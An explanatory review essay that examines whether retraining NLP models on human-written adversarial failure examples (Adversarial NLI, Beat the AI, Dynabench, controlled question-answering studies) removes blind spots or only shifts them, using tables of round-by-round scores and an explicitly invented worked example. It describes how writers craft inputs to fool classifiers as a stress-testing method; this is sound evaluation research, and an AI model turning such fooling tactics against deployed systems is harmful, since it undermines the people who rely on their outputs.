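# Does training on human-written failure examples remove a model's blind spots or only shift them?

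## Failure examples, and the difference between removing and shifting a blind spot

A text classifier or language model learns a task from examples with correct answers, and it usually does well on new inputs that resemble them. It can still have blind spots, which are kinds of input that people handle well but the model gets wrong unusually often. To find them, researchers pay people to write failure examples, which are inputs that the model gets wrong and whose correct answers other people confirm. They then train the model again with these examples added. Companies that build chatbots use a broader form of this practice called red-teaming, in which people make organised attempts to get a model to behave badly so that developers can measure or fix the failures.

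*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) had people write examples to fool models that judge whether a sentence follows from a passage. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) did the same with models that answer questions about a passage. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) concluded from these two early efforts that models can "overcome some of their existing blind spots through adversarial training", but that the best models still performed far worse than people and some inputs were still beyond their abilities.

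The word "some" leaves the main question open. The failures that remained after retraining may already have existed in parts of the task that no writer had reached, they may be the old failures in slightly different words, or retraining may have caused them. A score below human accuracy and a steady supply of successful attacks are consistent with all three explanations.

Dynabench is an open-source web platform for collecting such attacks. A writer types an input in a browser, immediately sees the probability the model gives each answer, and can look up which words most influenced the prediction. Other people then check the inputs that fooled the model. The platform opened with four tasks, which were inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Its verified error rate, the share of written examples that fool the model and whose label other people confirm, ranged from 33% for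 inference to 44% for hate speech, though Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing tasks because the interfaces and models differed. They wrote that "any model biases will be fixed in the limit" by people exploiting the weaknesses, as long as evaluators keep the tests from earlier rounds. No measurements made by 2021 could establish that, since the four tasks had only two to four rounds of data each.

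### One round of attack and retraining

Much of the evidence comes from two tasks. In one, natural language inference (NLI), the model reads a passage and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the passage entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. One passage in Adversarial NLI defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. A writer wrote the hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The passage contradicts this, but the model answered that the passage entails it.

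In span-based question answering, the model reads a passage and a question and marks the words in the passage that answer the question. One passage in the Beat the AI interface lists common American pests and mentions that wolves, once considered pests, are now protected. A writer might ask which former pest is now protected and mark "wolves"; a model that marks "coyotes" has failed. Two answers can differ by a word and both be acceptable, so Bartolo and colleagues scored the overlap between the model's answer and the person's. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that occur in the person's answer and the share of the person's words that occur in the model's. The model won if it scored above 40%. "New York City" against "New York" scores 80%, so the model would win.

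A round is one cycle of writing failure examples, checking them and retraining the model. In each round of Adversarial NLI, the writer received a passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label but seemed likely to fool the model. The model in the loop, meaning the one writers try to fool as they write, immediately returned its probabilities. If it was right, the writer tried again, up to five times per passage in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Writers therefore learned about the model as they went.

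When the model was wrong, two other people checked the example, and a third settled any disagreement. The melee hypothesis went to a third person because one checker thought the passage left the matter open. Nie and colleagues then set aside some of the confirmed failure examples for testing. They trained a new model on older data and the rest of the new data, including attempts that had not fooled the old model. The new model replaced the old one for the next round.

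Studies differ in how much agreement between checkers they require to confirm an example. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) kept an example only if three out of three checkers, or four out of five, agreed on the label. Beat the AI required only one matching answer from three checkers for a test question, and Bartolo and colleagues accepted that even this rule discarded some valid questions. A lax check counts mislabelled inputs as model failures, while a strict one discards hard inputs that people are also unsure about.

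In the better-known form of adversarial training, an algorithm makes small changes to existing inputs, such as altering a few pixels or characters, and researchers assume that the correct answer stays the same. People who write failure examples create whole new inputs and can draw on irony, world knowledge or the preceding conversation, so a person has to check the answer, and the range of possible attacks has no fixed limit.

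The idea came from a computer security contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It, in which people looked for flaws in one another's programs. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied it to language. Teams of builders supplied systems that classify film reviews as positive or negative, and teams of breakers made small edits to real sentences, hoping that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. In the organisers' illustration, "I love this movie!" becomes "I'm mad for this movie!", which a crude system may classify as negative because of the word "mad". About a quarter of the pairs broke any given system, and most of the successful pairs broke several. But nobody retrained a system on the results, and the breakers supplied their own labels, some of which the organisers later found questionable.

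In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) restored the repair step. They replaced the expert teams with paid crowdworkers, retrained a detector of offensive messages on what the workers wrote, and then repeated the cycle. Researchers had been bringing models into data collection since at least 2012, according to *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021).

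### Removal and two senses of a shift

Training removes a blind spot when the model makes fewer errors across the whole family of inputs, including wordings and writers absent from the training data. In the weaker sense of a shift, people uncover a failure that existed before retraining but that they find only afterwards, often because the weaknesses they used to target no longer produce errors. In the stronger sense, retraining causes a new failure on an input that the model used to get right. Only new failures count against the training, because uncovered failures were already there and somebody now knows about them. Either kind can occur even when the original blind spot has been removed.

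The standard measure of new failures comes from research on model updates in general. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a test input that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that are negative flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applies the same measure to language classifiers and reports that negative flips are common when developers update the classifiers.

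Newer releases of a model still fail some problems that older releases solved. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of short programming problems, the older release solved between 121 and 296, depending on the pair, and the newer one failed 17 to 40 of those. In another example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey. Such releases differ in much more than a batch of failure examples, so these results show only that an update can cause this kind of damage. To attribute the damage to the failure examples, researchers would need to compare the updated model with one retrained in the same way without them.

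### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An NLI model errs on 40% of hypotheses that require date arithmetic, 20% of those that depend on what a pronoun refers to, and 5% of plain paraphrases. Writers discover the date errors first. All their failure examples happen to state a person's age, which only half of date inputs do. The researchers retrain the model on these examples, and the table shows three possible results. Ordinary data, written for the same task with no model to fool, is 10% date inputs, 10% pronoun inputs and 80% paraphrases.

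| Error rate | Before | Full repair | Wording-only repair | Repair with damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, trained wording | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Dates, other wordings | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Pronouns | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Plain paraphrases | 5% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Ordinary data overall | 10% | 6.5% | 8.25% | 18.5% |

Full repair removes the blind spot. Wording-only repair does not, although it lowers the average error rate for the date family from 40% to 22.5%, which might look like progress. In the last column, the date errors are gone as thoroughly as under full repair, but the model now gets at least 15 of every 100 paraphrases wrong that it previously got right.

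Now let the writers attack again. They do not sample inputs at random; they go where the model fails. After a full repair they give up on dates, move to pronouns and succeed on 20% of tries. After a wording-only repair they may stay with dates, and as long as they have not worked out which wordings the training covered, they succeed on 22.5%. After a repair with damage they can use pronouns or paraphrases, at 20% either way. With 500 tries in each case, the gap between 20% and 22.5% is about one standard error, so the attack tells the researchers almost nothing about which of the three results they have. (A writer who does work out the surviving date wordings gets back to 40%, so the tie can break with time.)

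Repeated tries make repairs even harder to detect. If a writer has ten independent tries per passage, a 40% chance of success per try yields at least one success on 99% of passages, and a 20% chance still yields one on 89%. Counting broken passages would therefore show little of the improvement.

### Four measurements that tell the outcomes apart

The direct way to test whether training removed a blind spot is to give the model failure examples of the same kind that researchers kept out of training. If the blind spot is gone, the model gets most of them right in any wording, but if it learned only the wording, it gets right mainly those that sound like the training data. This test works only if the held-out examples differ enough from the training examples, which is why Nie and colleagues reserved some writers' work for testing alone.

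In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) fine-tuned an NLI model on 100 examples from a machine-made set meant to test numerical reasoning. Its accuracy on unseen items from that set rose to the level of its ordinary accuracy. The model had probably not learned arithmetic, because the unseen items shared a shortcut with the training items. In 35% of the items the hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same correct label. Three simple rules of this sort were enough to exceed 80% accuracy.

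In a fresh attack, people search again for failures in the retrained model and can try inputs that no fixed test contains. But their success rate depends on who the attackers are, which passages they use and how many tries they get. To account for this, Wallace and colleagues ran two attacks in parallel for 20 rounds, one on a model they updated after every round and one on a model they never changed. The success rate fell against the updated model but stayed roughly level against the unchanged one, varying somewhat because different writers took part. Without this comparison, a reader could attribute the fall to tired or less able writers. It is also useful to read what the attackers write. In the dialogue safety study, their scores fell for three rounds and rose again once they could exploit the preceding conversation.

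New failures show up on ordinary test data. In the invented example, damage to paraphrases raises the overall error from 10% to 18.5%. Liu and colleagues found that a question-answering model closed 60% of its gap on a challenge set but lost 7% on its original test. After three rounds of attack and repair, Dinan and colleagues' detector had dropped from 85% to 71% precision (the share of flagged messages that really were offensive) on its original data. An average can hide smaller damage. If paraphrase errors in the invented example had risen only from 5% to 8%, overall error would still have improved from 10% to 8.9%. Counting negative flips catches this. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on every earlier round as well as on good fixed test sets, because they worried about cyclical "progress", in which a model loses what it learned in earlier rounds while writers concentrate on its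 latest weakness.

The remaining measurement runs the same failure examples on models that no writer tried to fool. Each example was collected because one particular model got it wrong, so if other models fail on it too, the weakness is probably general. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports such a comparison over many models, but writers had targeted only two of them, too few to establish firmly how much worse a targeted model does.

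Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT, an early language model, on its original data with different random starts and no failure examples. They tested these copies on questions chosen because the original BERT had failed them, so its own score was zero. The copies matched 19.7% of the answers on average. A model trained on failure examples has to do clearly better than that before the improvement can be attributed to those examples.

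## Repeated rounds of human attack and retraining

Nie and colleagues ran the cycle of attack and retraining three times and collected 162,865 training examples. In round 1 the writers attacked BERT, which the researchers had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, two ordinary NLI collections with 943,000 examples in total. For round 2 the researchers switched to RoBERTa, a stronger language model of the same family, and trained it on SNLI, MultiNLI, the round 1 data and FEVER, a collection of factual claims paired with evidence. For round 3 they added the round 2 data to the training set.

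In both later rounds, the writers faced several copies of RoBERTa trained from different random seeds. The system picked one copy at random for each attempt, so nobody could succeed by learning the quirks of a single copy. The passages in rounds 1 and 2 were short extracts from Wikipedia, and round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
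|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 19,920 |
| Model disagreed with writer | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Mean tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Median seconds per confirmed failure | 125 | 189 | 157 | 190 |

The verified error rate more than halved between rounds 1 and 2, but we can't attribute the whole drop to the failure examples because too much else changed at the same time. RoBERTa, which replaced BERT, is a better model and was also trained on FEVER. Writers were also allowed ten tries instead of five. Extra tries mostly add failed attempts on passages where the writer is already stuck, which can lower the success rate per attempt even if the model hasn't changed.

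Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare, at least on Wikipedia passages. Both used the same type of model, source of passages and limit on tries, and the main difference was that the round 3 model had also trained on 45,460 examples from round 2. The verified error rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%, a drop of about a seventh. That is a modest improvement for so much data, and some of it could be due to the writers, because nobody attacked an unretrained model at the same time for comparison.

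The checking step also mattered more as the models improved. Other people confirmed about 62% of the apparent failures in round 1, but only about half in rounds 2 and 3. This means people disputed the labels of a larger share of the inputs that seemed to fool the model.

### Accuracy after each batch of data

Each round's test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so random guessing gives about 33% accuracy. Nie and colleagues tested models trained on increasing amounts of the data. The last two columns give accuracy on the ordinary collections.

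| Model and training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data and FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
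| RoBERTa, plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

Each round's data raised RoBERTa's score on that round's test by 15 to 25 points, but appeared to have no effect on the next round's test, or even to lower the score slightly. Training on round 1 data raised RoBERTa's round 1 score from 54.0% to 68.7%, but its round 2 score fell from 24.2% to 19.3%. Adding round 2 data then raised the round 2 score to 44.3% and left the round 3 score at 20.4%.

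The round 2 writers were attacking the RoBERTa trained on round 1 data, and the round 2 test contains only examples that fooled it. BERT scores exactly zero on round 1 for the same reason. RoBERTa scores above zero on round 2 only because there were several copies of it, and an example that fooled one copy did not always fool the others. RoBERTa's low score on round 2 is therefore not evidence that training on round 1 caused new failures.

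Such a test can be misleading. Suppose the old model gets 200 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and the retrained model gets 100 wrong, including 80 that the old model also missed. On a test built from those 100 inputs, the new model scores 0% and the old one scores 20%, although the new model makes half as many errors overall. The 20 inputs that only the old model gets right are genuine negative flips, but the test leaves out the 120 inputs that retraining fixed. Random variation can also produce flips on this scale, as Beat the AI showed with retrained copies of BERT.

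*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* measured this selection effect without human writers. An algorithm filtered existing test sets by removing the examples that were easy for a chosen model. When it filtered with the strongest of 18 models, no model scored above 45% on what was left of MultiNLI, although most had scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. Scores were lowest for models built from the same pretrained network as the one used for filtering. The algorithm also kept a disproportionate number of examples whose labels people disagreed about.

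BERT's scores on rounds 2 and 3 are easier to interpret because the writers in those rounds never saw BERT. Training on round 1 data raised its round 2 score from 28.9% to 32.6%, still no better than guessing. With 1,000 test examples, chance variation could produce a gain close to that size. On round 3 the gain was half a point. Most of the errors BERT made on round 2 examples after retraining were therefore errors it had already been making, which count here as uncovered failures rather than new ones.

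Even this comparison probably makes the round 1 data look less useful than it was. Writers in round 2 attacked a model that had already been trained on that data. Inputs that the model had learned to handle from that data were less likely to fool it, and so less likely to end up in the test. The round 2 test is therefore a sample of the problems that round 1 data does not solve, for RoBERTa at least and probably to a large extent for BERT.

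The results on earlier rounds are more encouraging. Adding round 2 data raised BERT's score on the round 1 test from 44.2% to 57.3%, and RoBERTa also kept improving on round 1 as later data came in. These results show no sign of the cyclical progress that worried Kiela and colleagues. The researchers included all the earlier data in each training run, which probably helped.

Most of the improvement also carried over to writers whose work the model had never seen. Before any training on failure examples, RoBERTa scored 31.1% on the three tests combined and 31.4% on the examples by writers who appear only in the tests. After all three rounds, it scored 53.7% and 49.7%. The gain was 18.3 points on unfamiliar writers and 22.6 points overall. Nie and colleagues called the difference negligible. It is small, but it suggests that the models picked up some habits of particular writers.

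Accuracy on ordinary data barely changed. RoBERTa stayed within half a point on both SNLI and MultiNLI, while BERT lost 0.4 points on SNLI and 1.1 on MultiNLI. This rules out large-scale damage from the failure examples, though the averages could hide smaller groups of negative flips.

### Which weaknesses closed

Nie and colleagues tested for particular weaknesses using the NLI stress tests, which other researchers had built using rules to test one difficulty at a time. They tuned two versions of RoBERTa on each test's development data, one trained on ordinary data and FEVER and the other on all the training data, and compared the results.

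| Stress test | Without the failure examples | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |

RoBERTa's score rose by 18.5 points on numerical reasoning and by about four on antonyms. It hardly changed on negation and word overlap, although there was plenty of room to improve on both. The paper still lists both among the tests on which the new data was "particularly useful". Nie and colleagues dropped word overlap from that list in their 2020 presentation slides but kept negation.

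Even the numerical result is ambiguous. RoBERTa finished at 80.6% on the same stress test where Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could exceed 80% accuracy. The failure examples clearly helped, since both versions of RoBERTa had the same chance to learn those rules during tuning. But the score doesn't show whether the examples helped the model to reason about quantities or just to find the rules sooner.

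Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, looked instead at the types of reasoning within the failure examples. They measured the average probability that a model gave to the correct label. On round 2 examples, adding the round 2 training data raised this from 0.19 to 0.50 where numbers mattered and from 0.20 to 0.41 where the model had to work out what a name or pronoun referred to. Selection makes the starting values too low, but it does so for every type, so the gains can still be compared. The gain was largest for numbers and at least 0.2 for every type, but no type came close to being fully repaired.

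The gains on the harder rounds may also depend less on reading the passage than they seem to. Nie and colleagues trained another RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. It had no proper way to decide whether the passage supported the hypothesis, yet it scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. RoBERTa with the passage scored 48.9% and 44.4%, so the passage added only about two points, compared with 24 in round 1.

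People leave hints in how they phrase a hypothesis, and tend to use more negative words in contradictions, for example. Hypothesis-only models trained on the ordinary collections scored no better than guessing on these tests, so a model must learn the useful hints from the new data. The attack itself may create some of them. A writer succeeds by finding examples where the patterns a model relies on lead to wrong answers. A model trained on those examples can then score higher by reversing the patterns, without getting better at understanding the text.

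Nie and colleagues thought the tests were too hard for the models of the time. As evidence, they trained RoBERTa on the new data alone, and it scored 86% on MultiNLI. A hypothesis-only model with the same training scored about 52%, so the failure examples did teach RoBERTa to use the passage, at least on ordinary inputs. The MultiNLI result doesn't show that RoBERTa used the passage on rounds 2 and 3, however, so its gains on those rounds are weaker evidence that training removed its blind spots.

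Results from later models support the view that the tests were hard but answerable. GPT-3, a much larger language model from 2020, scored 40.2% on round 3. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six newer models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Each model was given a few worked examples in the prompt instead of being retrained. The larger models did far better than a fine-tuned BERT on round 3, though none exceeded 70%. These were base models, which had not had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, so their scores are an outdated measure of what current systems can do.

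Madaan and colleagues also looked for leaked test items in the training data of two models they had trained. They found no convincing sign that leaks had raised the scores, but the check was weak for Adversarial NLI because almost every example shares some text with public web pages. If the scores are sound, larger models overcame many of these failures without fine-tuning on the failure examples. Researchers still use round 3 as a test, as in *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026).

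### Failure examples against the same amount of ordinary data

More training data of any sort might help, so Nie and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size. They trained one RoBERTa model on all 943,000 ordinary examples and another on the same set with about a sixth of the examples replaced by Adversarial NLI data. The replacement raised development-set accuracy from 48.0% to 73.3% for round one, from 24.8% to 42.4% for round two, and from 31.1% to 40.5% for round three. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

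The number of examples therefore does not explain the gains. But the two kinds of data differ in more than whether a model was in the loop. SNLI's passages are short image captions, whereas Adversarial NLI's are several sentences long, and the new training data comes from the same sources as the tests. A model could improve just by training on long encyclopedia passages. To separate this effect from that of adversarial writing, researchers would need examples written about the same passages without a model in the loop.

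The researchers also compared training on confirmed failures alone with training on the same number of unverified examples. The confirmed failures helped much more, especially in later rounds, where a model trained on the unverified examples did no better than guessing. The full training set contains both kinds, so its average example helps less than a confirmed failure.

### How the writers' tactics changed

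If retraining closes one blind spot, writers should move on to another, and the mix of tactics in the confirmed failures should change. To look for this change, Nie and colleagues had a linguist label 500 examples from each round with the types of reasoning they required, allowing several labels per example.

A numerical example from round 2 uses a passage about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 horror film with the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 years old and 15 years old. This was true of the two films in 2019, though it no longer is, but the model called it a contradiction. In a round 3 passage, a man answers a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The writer's hypothesis was that he gave some of that information, and the writer labeled it "contradiction". A logician might agree with the model's answer, "entailment",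 but both checkers agreed with the writer.

The paper reports that numbers mattered in 38% of round 1 examples and 32% of round 2 examples. For round 3, its table gives 10% and its text gives 17%. Williams and colleagues resolved this discrepancy by having one expert label all 3,200 development examples, which took several hundred hours. A second expert labelled 200 of them and agreed with the first on 92% of the decisions about broad types. By the first expert's labels, numbers mattered in 40.8% of examples in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3.

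The share of examples in which numbers mattered fell by about half in round 3. The model may have learned to handle numbers, leading the writers to try other kinds of example, but round 3 also added new kinds of passage. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, while stories often contain no numbers. Williams and colleagues found that numbers mattered in 39.7% of examples with Wikipedia passages, 17.2% of those with news and 3.5% of those with fiction. They warned that the type of text probably had a large effect on the results.

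We can calculate its size from their figures. Of the 3,200 examples, 2,200 have Wikipedia passages (all 2,000 from rounds 1 and 2, and 200 from round 3). Numbers matter in 39.7% of the 2,200, or about 873. Rounds 1 and 2 account for 793 of these, which leaves about 80 of the 200 in round 3, or 40%. So when the passages still came from Wikipedia, writers relied on numbers about as often as in round 1.

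Failures involving numbers stayed a roughly constant share of all failures, so they became rarer as the models improved overall, though the writers kept finding them. If the development examples are typical, about 7.5 of every 100 attempts in round 1 produced a confirmed failure involving numbers, compared with 3.1 in round 2 and 2.8 on the Wikipedia passages of round 3.

Some tactics became more common even on Wikipedia. Basic inferences, a label that covers negation, comparisons, conjunctions and word meanings, rose from 31% of examples in round 1 to 41% in round 2 and, by the same subtraction, stayed at about 42% in round 3. Most of the increase came when RoBERTa replaced BERT, so it may reflect the two models' different weaknesses more than the effect of retraining. Reasoning that needs outside knowledge or a sense of what is plausible rose from 58% to 63% and then to about 73%, though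 the last figure is based on only 200 examples.

### Beat the AI

Bartolo and colleagues varied the strength of the model under attack instead of retraining it between rounds. They trained three question-answering models on SQuAD, a large collection of ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages. From weakest to strongest, the models were BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. BiDAF is an older network that lacks the broad language training of the other two. Writers produced 12,000 questions against each model, and they succeeded on 59.4% of attempts against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa.

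Those rates are surprisingly close, given how differently the models did on ordinary questions. On SQuAD, BiDAF's F1 score was 77.5 and RoBERTa's was 93.6. F1 is the word-overlap measure that decided whether the model had won, here averaged over all questions and scaled from 0 to 100. RoBERTa avoided most of BiDAF's errors on ordinary questions, but people looking for failures still found them nearly three quarters as often as with BiDAF.

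The researchers labelled 100 questions from each set and found that the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those that fooled BiDAF. Writers trying to fool a model relied much more on paraphrase, outside knowledge and facts from several places in the passage. They also adapted to the model they were attacking. Questions asking for a comparison made up 11% of the set written against BiDAF, 1% of that against BERT and 3% of that against RoBERTa.

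The researchers then trained new copies of each model, giving each copy 10,000 questions from a single source. The ordinary questions came from SQuAD and were about the same passages, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of passage could explain a difference in scores. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over ten training runs. Natural Questions is a separate collection of ordinary questions.

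| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

On questions chosen because they had fooled RoBERTa, training on RoBERTa's own failures raised its score from 22.1 to 41.0. Training on BiDAF's failures raised it to 39.9, and the 1.1-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Failures from a much weaker model therefore gave almost all of the benefit. RoBERTa probably needed practice with harder kinds of question, which people write whenever the easy ones stop fooling a model. It is unlikely that the training worked by fixing weaknesses peculiar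 to RoBERTa.

That seems to conflict with Adversarial NLI, where training on BERT's failures from round 1 barely improved performance on the round 2 examples. The order of training and attack probably explains much of the difference. The models in Beat the AI had not seen any failure examples when the writers attacked them, so the tests still contain the many failures that such training can repair. In Adversarial NLI, the model had already trained on round 1 when the round 2 writers started, so they could collect only the failures that remained. Bartolo and colleagues did not have writers attack the retrained models, so their results show that training on the first batch of failure examples repairs many failures, but not how hard the remaining ones would be to find.

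When RoBERTa trained only on its own failures, its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 82.8 to 72.1. The loss was larger when the questions were written against a stronger model. Training on questions written against BiDAF, a weaker model, lowered the SQuAD score by only 2.8 points and raised the Natural Questions score by 4.1. RoBERTa's drop of nearly 11 points means that it failed many ordinary questions it would have answered correctly after ordinary training, though these averages don't show which ones.

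The loss disappeared when the researchers kept the ordinary data in the training set. RoBERTa trained on all of SQuAD scored 86.3 on SQuAD and 26.7 on the questions that had fooled it. Adding its 10,000 failure examples raised those scores to 86.5 and 45.9, and adding all three sets raised them to 86.9 and 52.7. People scored 73.7 on the questions that had fooled it, still far above the model's best score.

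## Controlled comparisons with ordinary training data

*Beat the AI* compared equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions about the same passages. But its ordinary questions came from SQuAD, whose writers worked years earlier under different instructions, so some of the difference in scores could be due to the writers rather than the model in the loop. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues addressed this problem by randomly assigning writers to produce either adversarial or ordinary questions.

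Of the 984 crowdworkers, 741 wrote questions. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a newer model of similar size, and a third wrote with no model to fool. The researchers had already trained both models on 23,100 questions from a version of Natural Questions (the original data). All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Writers received $0.75 for five questions about a passage, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for every question it got wrong. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced roughly 50,000 questions per group.

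### Three matched sets of questions

The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how people had written the questions. If three of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, for example, those three went into a fooling set. A second set got three drawn at random from the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and a third got three drawn at random from the five that an ordinary writer had produced for that passage. Repeating this for every passage on which somebody had fooled BERT gave three sets of 11,330 training questions, and each passage had the same number of questions in all three. The same procedure for ELECTRA gave three sets of 14,556.

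Comparing the fooling set with the ordinary set measures the whole effect of collecting failures. Comparing the random draw with the ordinary set measures the effect of trying to fool a model, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The same people wrote the fooling set and the random draw, so any difference between those two comes from keeping only the successes.

The sets in this last comparison overlap in kind. The BERT training passages average 3.3 questions out of five that fooled BERT, so at least two thirds of the random draw should also be questions that fooled it. The ordinary set contains failures too. BERT gave exactly the right answer to only 32.5% of the held-out ordinary questions about these passages, although nobody had written them to be hard for it.

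The checking was also lighter than in Adversarial NLI. Other workers reviewed about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20% of the reviewed ones were wrong. Most questions in the fooling set are therefore unconfirmed. Undetected labelling mistakes count as model failures and tend to end up in that set, so some of its questions are probably not failure examples.

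### Scores on adversarial and outside tests

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set. They tested the trained models on the questions from Beat the AI and on 12 outside datasets, which include biomedical questions, news stories, trivia and school textbooks. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores, the percentage of questions for which it marked exactly the right words. The new questions come from the BERT experiment. The last column is a plain average of the 12 published scores.

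| RoBERTa's training data | Fooled RoBERTa | Fooled BERT | Fooled BiDAF | 12 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 15.7 | 26.5 | 37.9 | 46.6 |
| Fooling questions | 21.9 | 30.2 | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| Random draw | 21.3 | 31.3 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 12.8 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| Original plus fooling | 25.2 | 35.9 | 49.6 | 42.2 |
| Original plus random draw | 24.6 | 35.7 | 50.6 | 47.0 |
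| Original plus ordinary | 16.1 | 26.6 | 43.4 | 47.7 |

Fooling questions improved scores on the adversarial tests. When the researchers added them to the original data, RoBERTa scored 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points higher on the three tests than when they added the same number of ordinary questions. (The paper's text gives these figures for models trained on the new questions alone, but its tables show gains of 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 for those models.) Ordinary questions barely changed the scores on the two hardest tests. The improvement carried over to questions that different writers had produced for another study, against differently trained models. So RoBERTa learned something general about hard questions, although it still failed about three quarters of those that had fooled an earlier RoBERTa.

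On the outside datasets the order reverses. RoBERTa did worse after training on fooling questions than after training on ordinary ones on 11 of the 12. The pattern for BERT was similar, with ordinary questions significantly better on nine. (Several of the published scores for ELECTRA repeat BERT's almost digit for digit, apparently by mistake, so they are harder to use.)

The exception for RoBERTa was DROP, where the fooling questions raised its score from 24.4 to 34.1. DROP's own writers also had to fool a model, and many of its questions involve numbers. In samples of 100 questions, 11 of the fooling questions, 18 from the random draw and seven of the ordinary ones required numerical reasoning. Training on the kind of question the writers had concentrated on seems to have helped RoBERTa on a test that required the same skill.

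The same concentration probably explains much of the loss elsewhere. In development sets of equal size, the number of questions beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the ordinary set to 103 in the random draw and 50 in the fooling set. "Who" questions fell from 220 to 182 to 159, and "what" questions rose from 416 to 492 to 587. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus asked about other things. A model trained on the fooling set therefore gets about a third as many "when" questions as one trained on ordinary data.

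Suppose a model scores 50% before any new training, 60% after training on 10,000 ordinary questions, and 55% after training on 10,000 questions written to fool models. The fooling questions improved the score by half as much as the ordinary ones, but the gap between 55% and 60% isn't evidence that they caused new failures. To find new failures, researchers have to compare what the model can do after training with what it could do before.

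### Adding the questions to the original data

The first row of the table provides that comparison, showing RoBERTa trained on the original data alone. Adding fooling questions lowered its average on the outside datasets from 46.6 to 42.2, and its score fell on 10 of the 12. The largest drops were from 74.4 to 61.3 on a dataset about relations between named things and from 39.7 to 28.2 on trivia questions paired with search results. A net fall of 13 points means at least 13 of every 100 questions went from right to wrong.

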